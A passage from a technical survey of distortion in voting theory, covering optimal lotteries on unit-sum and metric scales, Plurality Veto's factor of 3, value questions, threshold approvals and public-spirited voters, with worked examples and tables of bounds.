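The harmonic rule is more sensitive to the scale. A voter with unit-range utilities can value her third choice at 1, so the points are no longer upper bounds on the utilities. Ebadian and colleagues calculate that the rule's distortion then grows slightly faster than m to the power 2/3. They attribute the difference to strategyproofness, since Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had shown in 2014 that every strategyproof lottery has distortion of at least order m to the power 2/3 on this scale. The best growth rates are as follows.

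| Scale | Best lottery | Best strategyproof lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | √m | √(m log m) |
| Unit-range or approval | √m | m^(2/3) |
| No common scale | m | m |

For a thousand options, √m is about 32 and m^(2/3) is 100. Ensuring honest ballots therefore reduces welfare only a little if every voter has the same number of points to distribute, and considerably more if every voter may give full marks to as many options as she likes.

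Without a common scale, the best guarantee falls back to the order m of a blind draw, because both facts behind the proof are then missing. The few voters whom the committee leaves out may value x at any amount, and the blind draw cannot make up for them. So the whole improvement from m to √m depends on the assumption that one voter's preferences cannot count for vastly more than another's. The rankings themselves contain no evidence for this. (If the aim is to maximise the product of voters' utilities, called Nash welfare, the scale drops out of the comparison.)

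### The best lottery for a given set of ballots

A rule designed for the worst ballots may do needlessly badly on ordinary ones. Boutilier and colleagues showed that a computer can find the lowest-distortion lottery for any particular set of rankings by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist. But their program was large and slow to solve. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gave a smaller one, after proving that the worst utilities always take a simple form in which each voter values her top r options equally, at 1/r, and the rest at zero, with r varying from voter to voter.

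The reason is that every set of unit-sum utilities is a mixture of these patterns. Take a voter who values her three options at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same numbers come from giving a weight of 0.2 to the pattern (1, 0, 0), 0.2 to (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 0.6 to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). To test whether a lottery can lose more than a factor of d, the adversary picks an option x and tries to make the following quantity positive:

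(welfare of x) − d × (expected welfare of the lottery)

This is a sum over voters, and each voter's term is linear in her utilities. The score of a mixture of patterns is therefore the weighted average of those patterns' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. So for each option x and each voter, the adversary only needs to check m patterns.

The three-voter example is small enough to solve by hand. The rankings are 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 1-3-2. All three voters prefer option 1 to option 3, so the best lottery can give option 3 no probability. Let p be the probability of option 1 and 1 − p that of option 2. The adversary has two main lines of attack:

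- To make option 1 the best, he lets the first and third voters care only about option 1 and makes the second voter indifferent among all three. Option 1 then has a welfare of 7/3 and the lottery has 2p + 1/3.
- To make option 2 the best, he lets the second voter care only about option 2 and makes the other two voters indifferent. Option 2 then has a welfare of 5/3 and the lottery has (1 − p) + 2/3.

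Raising p reduces the loss in the first case and increases it in the second, so the best p is the one that makes the two ratios equal. At p = 10/17, both are 17/11, or about 1.545, and none of the remaining patterns gives a higher ratio. The best lottery therefore elects option 1 with a probability of about 59% and option 2 with a probability of about 41%. The best deterministic rule elects option 1 and can lose a factor of 2.5.

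In larger problems the computer has to find d and the probabilities together, which is difficult because the condition multiplies one by the other. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues avoid this by treating each product as a single unknown. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the products add up to d, so the program minimises their sum. The number of unknowns and conditions grows with nm, rather than with nm² as in the older program. For 1,000 voters and 50 options, that means tens of thousands instead of millions.

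Both programs were tested on 7,742 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The new program had a median time of 0.84 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the old one, and finished 99% of cases in under a minute. If an organisation wants to keep another rule, a separate, faster algorithm can compute the distortion of the lottery that rule produces.

The lottery from this program is at least as good as the stable lottery rule's on every set of ballots, so it also has the 2√m guarantee. The stable lottery rule is still useful as proof that such a guarantee is possible.

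### Exact figures for up to five options

In elections with three or four candidates, a constant factor may matter more than the difference between growth rates of √m and √(m log m). Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues therefore calculated exact worst cases for positional lotteries, which draw a voter at random and then pick her first, second or later choice with fixed probabilities. These lotteries are easy to explain, and they are strategyproof as long as no rank has a higher probability than the one above it.

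Finding the exact worst case requires searching over all possible ballots as well as all utilities. Because the worst utilities have a simple form, there are at most 2^m − 2 types of voter to consider with m options, or 30 with five. The remaining problem is to find how many voters of each type produce the worst case, which standard software can solve for up to five options.

| Lottery | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options |
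|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best positional lottery | 1.500 | 1.870 | 2.188 | 2.474 |
| Harmonic points, no blind draw | 1.556 | 1.987 | 2.354 | 2.682 |
| One of a random voter's top two | 2.000 | 2.414 | 2.743 | 3.078 |
| Borda points | 1.522 | 2.000 | 2.556 | 3.148 |
| Harmonic rule, with the blind draw | 1.714 | 2.276 | 2.751 | 3.173 |
| A random voter's first choice | 1.522 | 2.155 | 3.000 | 4.000 |
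| Anything but a random voter's last choice | 1.522 | 2.414 | 3.621 | 4.828 |
| Any lottery, at least | 1.500 | 1.835 | 2.092 | 2.303 |

The harmonic rule has the best growth rate of all positional lotteries, but with five options it does worse than drawing in proportion to Borda points. The blind half is to blame. With three options, if all voters rank the same one first and care about nothing else, the harmonic rule elects it only 44% of the time, which accounts for the 2.276 in the table. Dropping the blind half gives the lowest figure among the familiar lotteries for three, four and five options. (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues call the original version the "Golden Rule" and keep the name "Harmonic Rule" for the version without the blind draw.)

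Drawing a random voter's first choice does badly for the opposite reason, as it never elects an option that everyone ranks second. With five options, suppose four equal groups have different first choices but the same second choice, and every voter splits her utility equally between her top two. The shared second choice has a welfare of n/2, and each of the others has n/8. The lottery always elects one of the others, so it loses a factor of 4 in welfare.

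The best positional lottery falls between these two. With five options, it picks the drawn voter's first choice 66% of the time, her second 21%, her third 9%, her fourth 4% and her last never. Its worst case of 2.474 is about 7% above the lower bound for all lotteries, so a strategyproof rule loses very little with five options. The lower bound comes from a computer search for difficult ballots. The search may have missed the hardest ones, so the real gap could be smaller.

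For comparison, Plurality's worst case is 3 with two options and 13.5 with five. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* also lists scores for deterministic positional rules, but the lower worst cases it reports for them, 8.3 with four options and 11.4 with five, can't be right. If every voter ranks the same option second and first places are split evenly among the others, the listed scores elect that option even though nobody ranks it first, which makes the distortion unbounded. The figures for lotteries come from a different calculation and are not affected.

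With only a handful of options, the exact figures favour either harmonic points without the blind draw or the best positional lottery with its tuned probabilities, the opposite of what the growth rates suggest. The original harmonic rule must eventually do better than the version without the blind draw as the number of options grows, but the search is too slow beyond five options to find where this happens. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues conjecture that there is no fast way to compute these worst cases.

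## Voters and options as points in space, 2015 to 2026

On the unit-sum scale, every guarantee gets weaker as the number of options, m, grows. In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proposed a different assumption, under which some rules have the same guarantee for any number of options. Voters and options are points in a space, the distance from a voter to an option measures how bad that option is for her, and she ranks nearer options higher. The space can have one dimension, such as left to right in politics, or one for every issue. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) also gives an example with physical distances, in which customers rank possible sites for a new facility by how far away they are.

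The rule still uses only rankings. Its metric distortion is the largest possible ratio of the voters' total distance from the winner to their smallest total distance from any option, over all positions of voters and options that fit the rankings. A perfect score is again 1.

Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For two voters u and v and two options x and y, it follows that

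d(u, y) ≤ d(u, x) + d(v, x) + d(v, y)

Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that this model needs no unit-sum or similar scaling, because distances in the shared space already put all voters' losses on one scale. If two options are a distance of 1 apart, no voter can lose more than 1 when the group switches from one to the other. So a single voter can't outweigh a million others, which could happen with unrestricted utilities.

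### The midpoint example

Suppose half of n voters rank option a first, the other half rank option b first, and the rule elects a. Let the options be a distance of 1 apart, with all of a's supporters at the midpoint and all of b's supporters exactly at b. The voters' total distance to a is n/2 × 1/2 + n/2 × 1 = 3n/4, while their total distance to b is only n/4. If the rule elects b, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a total distance below 3 times the minimum. Choosing the winner with a fair coin gives an expected total distance of n/2, twice the minimum.

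The tie isn't essential. Ghodsi, Latifian and Seddighin (2020), in *On the Distortion Value of Elections with Abstention*, place 49% of voters at the left-hand option and 51% just to the right of the midpoint. The majority's choice then has almost three times the total distance to voters that the other option has. They doubt that voters so close to indifferent would turn out. In one version of their model, a voter's probability of voting is the difference between her distances to the two options, divided by their sum, so voters at the midpoint never vote and voters located at an option always do. The total distance from all voters to the option with more expected votes is then at most 1.522 times the total for the other.

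With two options, the total distance from voters to the majority winner is never more than 3 times their total distance to the other option. Ghasemi and colleagues give a short proof that also shows how this bound depends on the size of the majority. The distance between a and b is again 1, and s is the share of the n voters who prefer a. Each of these voters is at least 1/2 away from b, so the total distance to b is at least sn/2. Each of the other voters is at most 1 farther from a than from b, so the total distance to a is at most (1 − s)n greater than the total distance to b. It is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − s)/s times the total distance to b. This bound is 3 for an even split and 2.33 for a majority of 60%.

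The argument applies to any pair of options, however many others there are, so an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote has a metric distortion of at most 3. On the unit-sum scale, the distortion of such an option has no finite bound. In a space, if the option is far from the voters, the options that most of them rank below it are at least as far from those voters.

### Vote splitting and Copeland's factor of 5

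Plurality and Borda both have a metric distortion of 2m − 1 with m options. For Plurality with ten options, suppose each option is the first choice of a tenth of the n voters, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of w. The other nine options and their supporters are all at one point, a distance of 1 from w, and w's supporters are halfway between that point and w. The voters' total distance to w is then n/20 + 9n/10, which is 19 times their total distance of n/20 to any other option.

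Those nine options are identical and split 90% of the vote, so the spoiler effect increases metric distortion, though it barely changes unit-sum distortion. In the earlier example with 100 voters, 66 rank a last but split their first places among similar options b1, b2 and so on. If Plurality elects a, the voters' total distance to the winner can be 4.9 times the minimum. If b1 wins, that distance is never more than 2.03 times the minimum, however many similar options there are.

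Copeland has a metric distortion of 5. The proof starts with a majority that prefers w to z. Pair each voter v who prefers z with a different voter u who prefers w. Going from v to w by way of u gives

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, u) + d(u, w) ≤ d(v, u) + d(u, z) ≤ 2d(v, u) + d(v, z)

So v loses at most 2d(v, u) when w replaces z. This is at most twice the sum of the two voters' distances to any point y. Adding up the pairs gives

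cost of w ≤ cost of z + 2 × cost of y

*Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) proves a more general form of this inequality. Let y be the best option. A Copeland winner w either beats y or beats some z that beats y. In the second case, z's total distance from the voters is at most 3 times y's, and w's is at most z's plus twice y's, so w's is at most 5 times y's.

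Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl conjectured that some deterministic rule has a distortion of 3. They suspected it was Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority results from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. As Anshelevich and colleagues recount, Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala found in 2017 that Ranked Pairs has a distortion of at least 5, and David Kempe later showed that its distortion grows like the square root of m. In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang designed a rule with a distortion of 2 + √5, about 4.236. They also described a condition that would guarantee a distortion of 3, but could not show that some option always meets it.

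### How Plurality Veto reaches 3

Gkatzelis and colleagues settled the conjecture in 2020 with a rule called Plurality Matching. It elects an option w for which every voter can be assigned a partner, with no two voters sharing one, so that each voter likes w at least as much as her partner's first choice. A voter may be her own partner. Most of their proof shows that such an option always exists.

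In *Plurality Veto* (2022), Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe gave a simpler way to find one. Their rule is the token procedure of Pruned Plurality Veto without the pruning. Each voter puts a token on her first choice, and the voters then take turns removing a token from the option they like least among those that still have tokens. The rule works as follows on the seven ballots that earlier separated Plurality, Borda and Copeland.

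| Turn | Voter's ranking | Removes a token from | Tokens left: a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | a b c d | c | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | a b c d | c | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | a c d b | b | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | b c d a | a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | b c d a | a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | c d b a | a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | c d b a | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option b has the last token and wins, as it does under Copeland, but the order of turns can change the winner. Option c wins if the turns go to the two voters who rank b first, then the two who rank c first, then the voter with the ranking a c d b, and then the remaining two. Option a can't win in any order, because it has three tokens and four voters rank it last, although it was the safest choice on these ballots on the unit-sum scale. In *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), Kizilkaya and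 Kempe presented a version of the rule that does not depend on the order and keeps the factor of 3.

The tokens provide the partners. The winner w still has a token until the last turn, so a voter i who removes a token from some option c likes w at least as much as c. Another voter, j, put that token there because c is her first choice, and j becomes i's partner. Each token has one owner and one remover, so nobody serves twice. Let y be the best option. The proof then takes three steps:

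1. Voter i likes w at least as much as c, so d(i, w) ≤ d(i, c).
2. By the triangle inequality, d(i, c) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, c).
3. Option c is j's first choice, so d(j, c) ≤ d(j, y).

Together these give d(i, w) ≤ d(i, y) + 2d(j, y). In the sum over all voters, each voter appears once as i and once as j, so the total distance from the voters to w is at most 3 times their total distance to y.

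The bound is tighter if voters are close to their favourites. If every voter's distance to her first choice is at most α times her distance to any other option, step 3 contributes α instead of 1 and the factor falls to 2 + α. When voters elect one of themselves and each ranks herself first, α is zero and the factor is 2.

With a hundred options, the best deterministic guarantee is thus 3 in the metric model, compared with at least 4,901 on the unit-sum scale. Letting options arrive one at a time also worsens the guarantee much less in the metric model. Ghasemi and colleagues show that the best guarantee is then √13 (about 3.61) for three options and at most 4.236 for any number of options.

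A factor of 3 in average distance can, however, mean a larger factor in welfare. Suppose a voter's utility for an option is 1 minus her distance from it. If the best option's average distance from voters is 0.3 and the winner's is 0.9, their average utilities are 0.7 and 0.1, so welfare falls by a factor of 7.

### Lotteries between 2.1126 and 2.1248

Picking a random voter's first choice gives a metric distortion of 3 − 2/n, which is barely better than Plurality Veto when there are many voters. The midpoint example shows only that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2, and researchers at first conjectured that 2 was attainable. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan raised the lower bound to about 2.1126 in 2022, before anyone had improved the upper bound.

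| Date | Lottery | Metric distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Maximal lotteries mixed with a new rule, RaDiUS | 2.753 |
| August 2026 | Maximal lotteries and a randomised Plurality Veto, half each | 2.5 |
| August 2026 | Stable lotteries with a random number of draws | 2.1441 |
| September 2026 | A broader class of stable lotteries | 2.1248 |

The first of these results comes from *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023), by Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu. Its bound was the best known for about three years, until Fabian Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026), and Qilin Ye independently lowered it to 2.5. Shah then lowered it to 2.1441. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026), by Cai, Frank and colleagues, gives the lowest bound so far.

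A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average in pairwise votes. If there are two options and 51% of voters prefer a to b, it always elects a, whose total distance from the voters can be almost three times b's. A stable 2-lottery has probabilities chosen so that, for any challenger, a random voter prefers the challenger to both of two independent draws at most a third of the time. The winner is then a single draw from the lottery. With the same 51% majority, a wins with probability only 53%, and the expected total distance is at most about 2.02 times the minimum.

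Cai and colleagues prove that stable 2-lotteries never lose more than a factor of 7/3, even though they need only the share of voters who prefer each option within every set of three. Shah's lottery satisfies a similar condition in which the number of draws is random and may be 1, 2, 9 or 10. Cai and colleagues allow a wider choice of conditions and show that no lottery of their type can guarantee a factor below 2.1232. Closing the remaining gap therefore requires another kind of rule, although the gap is now too small to matter in practice.

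The two latest results are preprints only weeks old. Shah obtained his proofs by guiding the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit that model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas in their analysis. Both papers use computer verification for part of the final bound.

Lotteries that use less information from the ballots have weaker guarantees. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best possible factor is 3 for a lottery that uses only the vote counts in pairwise contests, and 4 for one that uses only which option won each contest.

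### Rules that do well in both models

A group that doesn't know which model fits its members may want a rule that is reasonably safe in both, but most of the rules so far are not. Copeland has a metric distortion of 5 but unbounded distortion on the unit-sum scale. Plurality has the best unit-sum growth rate, but its metric distortion grows with m. The harmonic and stable lottery rules both include a blind draw, which makes their metric distortion infinite. If all voters stand exactly on one option, its total distance from them is zero, so any chance of electing an option elsewhere makes the ratio infinite.

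Vasilis Gkatzelis, Mohamad Latifian and Nisarg Shah offered two solutions in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), both with constant metric distortion. Pruned Plurality Veto guarantees unit-sum distortion of order m squared. The lottery Truncated Harmonic has unit-sum distortion of order square root of m, apart from logarithmic factors.

When voters and options are points in space, pruning does little harm because the pruned options have few supporters. With the earlier cut-off of n/(2m) first places, more than half the voters still have their favourite. At least one of these voters is no more than twice as far from the best option, x, as the average voter is, and her favourite is at least as near to her as x. Her favourite is therefore at most four average distances from x, so its total distance from the voters is at most five times that of x. Plurality Veto picks a winner whose total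 distance is at most 3 times the smallest among the remaining options, and so at most 15 times that of x. This bound is loose, but it does not grow with m.

### Ranking all the options

In August 2026 Kizilkaya and colleagues extended metric distortion to choosing a full ranking, which a university needs for a waiting list and an agency needs to fund proposals in order. Each voter gives every position in the ranking a weight, with higher positions counting at least as much as lower ones. Her cost for a ranking is the sum of her distances to the options, each multiplied by the weight of that option's position.

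If these weights are known, a rule can again guarantee a factor of 3. It fills the first position using a version of Plurality Veto in which a voter's influence is proportional to her weight for that position, removes the winner from the ballots, and repeats. In general, choosing an option within a factor of 3 of the best available at every step can produce a ranking whose weighted total distance from the voters is 6 times the minimum, because the option that belongs in the third position may already be in the first. Plurality Veto avoids this because the proof of its guarantee uses only y's location in space, so it holds whether or not y is still available. For Copeland, the factor lies between 5 and 7.

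If the weights are unknown but the same for everyone, repeating a rule with a single-winner distortion of 3 still gives a factor of at most 3. The bound drops to 2 if the last position counts half as much as the first, and to 1 if all positions count equally.

The guarantee disappears when voters can have different, unknown weights. Kizilkaya and colleagues place two voters and two options a distance of 1 apart, with each voter standing on her favourite. The rule has to put one option first, say a. If b's supporter cares a hundred times as much about the first position as a's supporter does, the ranking's total weighted distance is a hundred times the minimum, and this ratio has no upper limit. Scaling each voter's weights to add up to 1 restores a bound, but it grows with m and lies between m/2 and 8m + 3.

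### When the spatial assumption is plausible

The ordinary single-winner model avoids this problem by assuming that a unit of distance reduces every voter's welfare by the same amount. The triangle inequality then implies that if one voter likes x and y, and another likes x, the second must also like y, or at least not dislike it much, which one can check against experience. If the three known distances are each 1, the second voter's distance to y can't exceed 3.

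This assumption is often reasonable in left-right politics. A voter who likes two parties probably stands near both, so the parties are close together, and another voter who likes one is unlikely to find the other intolerable. The assumption is just as reasonable for choosing where to put a library, where each voter's loss is a physical distance.

People's moral objections to a text need not follow this pattern. Suppose a hospital votes on two drafts of its code of conduct, which differ only in a sentence that allows staff to help patients die. One voter has no view on the matter and objects to each draft with strength 1. Another objects with strength 1 to the draft without the sentence, but considers the other a grave wrong and objects to it with strength 100. The inequality would require this last objection to be at most 3. Adding a dimension for views on assisted dying does not help, because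 it would have to put the drafts at least 99 apart, and the indifferent voter would then be far from at least one of them.

If 60 of 100 voters are indifferent between two drafts but happen to rank the contested one first, while the other 40 object to it, majority rule elects the contested draft. Its total disutility is 4,060, about 41 times the other draft's 100, whereas the metric model limits this ratio to 2.33 for a majority of this size. The same can happen with many drafts when each contains a clause that a different minority cannot accept and most other voters hardly notice.

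Cai and colleagues defend the model by saying that it need not describe reality. A low-distortion rule has to do well in every space that fits the rankings, which they take as a sign that it does not behave unreasonably. That is a good reason to prefer Plurality Veto to Plurality, but the numerical guarantee still depends on the triangle inequality, which all those spaces obey. We can't tell from the ballots whether the inequality holds, because every set of rankings fits some space that obeys it. One can always place each voter at distances between 1 and 2 from the options, in the order of her ranking.

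A group that expects such objections could choose a rule that gives minorities more power to block an option. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, describe a family of rules in which a higher number k gives minorities more protection. Metric distortion also rises with k, from 3 at k = 1 to 5 at k = 2 and 7 at k = 3, up to a maximum of 2m − 1, where m is the number of options.

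## Asking voters for more than a ranking, 2011 to 2026

Specifying a full ranking of 100 options takes about 525 bits, or 525 yes-or-no answers. A deterministic rule that uses all of this information can still lose a factor of at least 4,901 in welfare on the unit-sum scale, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. A much shorter ballot can do better if it includes some information about the strength of preferences.

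### Votes in proportion to utility

Caragiannis and Procaccia gave an early example in their work on rovers, published in a journal in 2011. No fixed instruction for turning a rover's utilities into one vote can guarantee distortion below order m squared, where m is the number of options, but a randomized instruction can. Each rover votes for one option at random, with probability equal to its unit-sum utility for that option. An option's expected number of votes then equals its welfare, the sum of all the rovers' utilities for it.

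In the two-option example with 1,000 voters, the 500 indifferent voters in effect toss coins and the other 500 all name b, so a gets about 250 votes and b about 750, which matches the options' welfare. The standard deviation of these counts is about 11, so a has practically no chance of winning, whereas ordinary ballots would have produced a tie.

The method needs many voters for each option. With 100 options and 100,000 voters, the best option gets at least 1,000 votes on average, and an option with half its welfare would overtake it only if chance shifted the gap between their vote counts by about 13 standard deviations. With only 100 voters, the best option may get just one vote on average, and the counts are mostly noise.

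Each vote takes only 7 bits, but the scheme suits machines better than people. A person would have to know her utilities and follow the random draw even when doing so is against her interest. With two options, a voter who wants her favourite to win should name it every time, and if everyone does this, the rule reduces to Plurality.

### A few questions about value

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) keeps the rankings and adds a few questions per voter, each about how much one option is worth to her. In the simplest rule, each voter states the values of her top q options, and the option with the highest total wins. With m options, the best option's welfare is at most 1 + (m − 1)/q times the winner's. For 100 options, this bound is 100 with one question per voter and 10.9 with ten.

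The proof compares the best option x with the winner, whose stated total is R:

1. Voters who have x among their top q options state their values for it, and these add up to at most R.
2. Any other voter values x at no more than the average of her q answers. Added up over voters, these averages are at most 1/q of the stated totals of the other m − 1 options, and each of those totals is at most R.

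Neither step assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1. The answers show how much each voter stands to gain or lose, as long as voters answer in a unit that means the same to everyone, such as hours saved.

A more elaborate rule uses binary search. With 100 options, a voter first gives the value of her favourite, say 40. She then gives the value of the option halfway down her ranking, and the search keeps halving the range until it finds the last option worth at least a tenth of the favourite, or 4. This takes about seven questions. If the first six options pass, the rule counts the favourite as 40, the other five as 4 each and the rest as zero, and it elects the option with the highest total across all voters. Options that pass are worth at most ten times the value counted for them, and options that fail are worth less than a tenth of the favourite. These bounds limit the loss to a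 factor of 20, or 2√m for m options.

Further searches with other cut-offs reduce the loss. With on the order of log² m questions per voter, where m is the number of options, the loss factor stays below a constant for any m. But this beats asking about each voter's top choices only when m is large.

| Options | Questions per voter | Loss at most, asking about top choices | Loss at most, binary search |
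|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 13.4 | 20 |
| 100 | 43 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 668 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 183 | 56 | 3.9 |

Answering 43 questions is also a lot of work for someone who has just ranked 100 options. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) therefore studies rules that ask each voter a small, fixed number of questions. With q questions per voter, the paper's rule has distortion of order m^(1/q), so two questions give order √m and three give order ∛m. For any fixed number of questions, no deterministic rule has distortion that grows more slowly with m.

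In rough outline, the method for two questions and 100 options first asks each voter how much she values her favourite, and her answer becomes her weight. The rule then picks about ten options so that, for any other option, the voters who prefer it to all ten hold only a small share of the total weight. The second question asks each voter how much she values her favourite among the ten. Any other option can be valuable mainly to voters who value one of the ten at least as highly, so the answers cover most of the welfare at stake.

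The constants may be large. As with the committees behind the stable lottery rule, there may be no single set of ten that keeps the share of dissatisfied voters below a tenth. The general existence result that Ebadian and Shah cite allows a share about 32 times as large, which is more than 100% and so no restriction for a set of ten. With 100 options, the simple rule has the more useful guarantee.

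It is still unclear how many questions a constant factor requires. According to Ebadian and Shah's overview, a lower bound in *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) implies at least order log m. The binary-search rule needs order log² m. Returns diminish quickly in a related problem, in which two groups rank each other and a rule must pair them so that no two people would rather leave their partners for each other. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) shows that one value question per person limits the loss to a factor of 2. With 1,000 people on each side, guaranteeing a factor of 1.1 takes at least 17 questions.

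### Mistaken and exaggerated answers

These guarantees assume that people can put numbers on their preferences, and researchers used rankings because that is difficult. Amanatidis and colleagues note that moderate errors do little harm. If every answer lies between half and twice the true value, the bound for the top-choices rule grows by at most a factor of 4.

An easier type of question doesn't require voters to state a number. It asks whether one option is worth at least, say, half as much as another. A voter can answer by choosing between the first option for certain and a 50% chance of the second, with nothing otherwise, though this assumes that she is risk-neutral. On the unit-sum scale, order log squared of m such questions are enough to get within a constant factor of the best possible welfare.

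Exaggeration is harder to deal with. If answers have no upper limit, a single voter can decide the result by claiming that her favourite is worth a million. The unit-sum scale caps each answer at 1. Suppose voters are asked only about their favourites, and they rank honestly but overstate their favourites' value. If everyone claims the full 1, the rule elects Plurality's winner, so the question brings no benefit. If only some exaggerate, the loss is still at most a factor of m squared, the simple bound for Plurality.

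Errors in both directions can do more damage, because the winner's supporters may overstate their values while a better option's supporters understate theirs. In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) assume the rankings are reliable but treat the stated values as predictions that may be completely wrong. They ask how much a rule can gain when the predictions are right without losing too much when they are wrong.

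The dilemma is severe for deterministic rules. Take the earlier ballots, on which nine of ten options share the first places equally and everyone ranks the tenth second, and suppose all voters say they value their top two equally. If this is true, the tenth option has nine times the welfare of any other. But a rule with a finite guarantee cannot choose it, because the stated values may be false. When they are true, the rule therefore loses a factor of 9 in welfare, even though every voter has stated all her values. With m options, the factor is m − 1.

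Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give a rule with an adjustable level of trust in the stated values. At the highest level, it loses order m if the values are right and order m cubed if they are wrong. At the lowest, it loses order m squared either way. They prove that no deterministic rule has a better trade-off.

A coin toss avoids most of this dilemma. On heads, the group elects the option with the highest total stated value, and on tails it uses a good rank-only rule. The loss is at most a factor of 2 if the stated values are right, and at most twice the rank-only rule's loss if they are wrong. For the stable lottery rule with 100 options, that second bound is a factor of 40. A group that distrusts the stated values can use them with a lower probability. How low depends on how reliable people's answers are, which these theorems don't address.

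### Ticking every option above a threshold

Threshold approvals require less precision from voters. The organiser announces a threshold, and each voter ticks every option worth at least that much to her. Ebadian and colleagues report a result by Benadè and others on participatory budgeting, in which residents choose a set of public projects that fits a fixed budget. With rankings and a lottery rule, the known guarantee is of order √m log m, while threshold approvals reduce it to order log² m.

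The single-winner case shows why thresholds help. Suppose there are 100 options and each voter divides 1 point among them. The organiser draws one of nine thresholds at random (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/512), and voters tick every option to which they gave at least that much. The option with the most ticks wins.

An option gets at least t points from each voter who ticks it at threshold t. A voter who values the best option at 0.2 would tick it at 1/8 and at every lower threshold, and these thresholds add up to about 0.25. In general, the thresholds at which a voter ticks an option add up to at least its value to her minus 1/512. At each threshold, the winner has at least as many ticks as the best option. Since each threshold is drawn with probability 1/9, the winner's expected welfare is at least a ninth of the best option's, less a small correction, so the loss is at most a factor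 of about 11. For 10,000 options, using 17 thresholds limits the loss to a factor of about 18, while every rank-only lottery can lose a factor of at least 50.

The organiser can also draw thresholds uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter who values an option at 0.2 then has a 20% chance of ticking it, so the number of ticks is an unbiased estimate of the option's welfare, as are votes in proportion to utility. Amanatidis and colleagues mention a rule of this type, by Bhaskar and others, whose distortion approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

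A voter can still exaggerate by ticking her favourite at every threshold, but this adds only one tick to its count at each. She also has to judge whether an option is worth, say, a sixteenth of all her points, which depends on the other options on the list.

### How many bits a ballot needs

If ballots can take any form, a 10-bit ballot can have a far better deterministic guarantee than a full ranking of 100 options, which takes 525 bits. Suppose each of many voters names her favourite option, which takes 7 bits, and reports its value rounded down to a power of two, which takes 3 more. Electing the option with the highest total reported value then loses at most a factor of 200 in welfare.

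In 2020, Debmalya Mandal, Nisarg Shah and David Woodruff worked out the best possible trade-off between distortion and the amount of information each voter gives. As Ebadian and Shah summarise it, achieving a distortion of d with m options requires about m/d bits per voter if the questions are fixed and about m/d³ if they are chosen partly at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ebadian and colleagues attribute the first rate to deterministic rules and the second to lotteries. For 100 options and a distortion of 2, the formulas give 50 and 12.5 bits, though the omitted factors could change these figures considerably.

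With votes in proportion to utility, 7 bits are enough to bring the distortion close to 1, but only when there are many more voters than options. This does not break the limit, which covers electorates of any size. In a small group, random errors do not average out, so each person has to supply more information.

In their reading list, Anshelevich and colleagues describe the number of bits as a measure of cognitive burden, but it is a rough one. Naming a favourite among 128 options takes little thought, even though the answer is 7 bits long. Saying whether one option is worth three times as much as another takes only one bit but may require a good deal of thought.

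In the spatial model, a distortion factor of 3 is possible with full rankings, but distortion can be much larger when voters give only part of their rankings. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* proves that if each voter compares only t pairs of the m options, the best possible distortion is of order m/t. In practice, people often make only a few comparisons each, for instance in the training of language models and on Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements.

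### Voters who take others into account

Instead of changing the ballot, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, change the assumption about how people fill it in. Each voter ranks options by a mixture of her own utility and the average utility of all n voters:

(1 − γ) × u_i(x) + γ × W(x)/n

Here γ is her level of public spirit, between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 she considers only herself, as in the standard model.

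A small amount of public spirit can reverse a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 voters value option a at 1 and option b at 0, while the other 40 value a at 0 and b at 100. Self-interested voters elect a, although b gives about 67 times as much total welfare. The average utilities are 0.6 for a and 40 for b, so members of the majority switch to b once γ, the weight they place on average utility rather than their own, exceeds about 2.5%.

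This gives a general limit on the loss. If a voter ranks a above b although b has more total welfare, she must personally gain enough from a to make up for the difference. With a share s of voters ranking a above b, adding up these gains shows that

W(b)/W(a) ≤ 1 + (1 − γ)/(γs)

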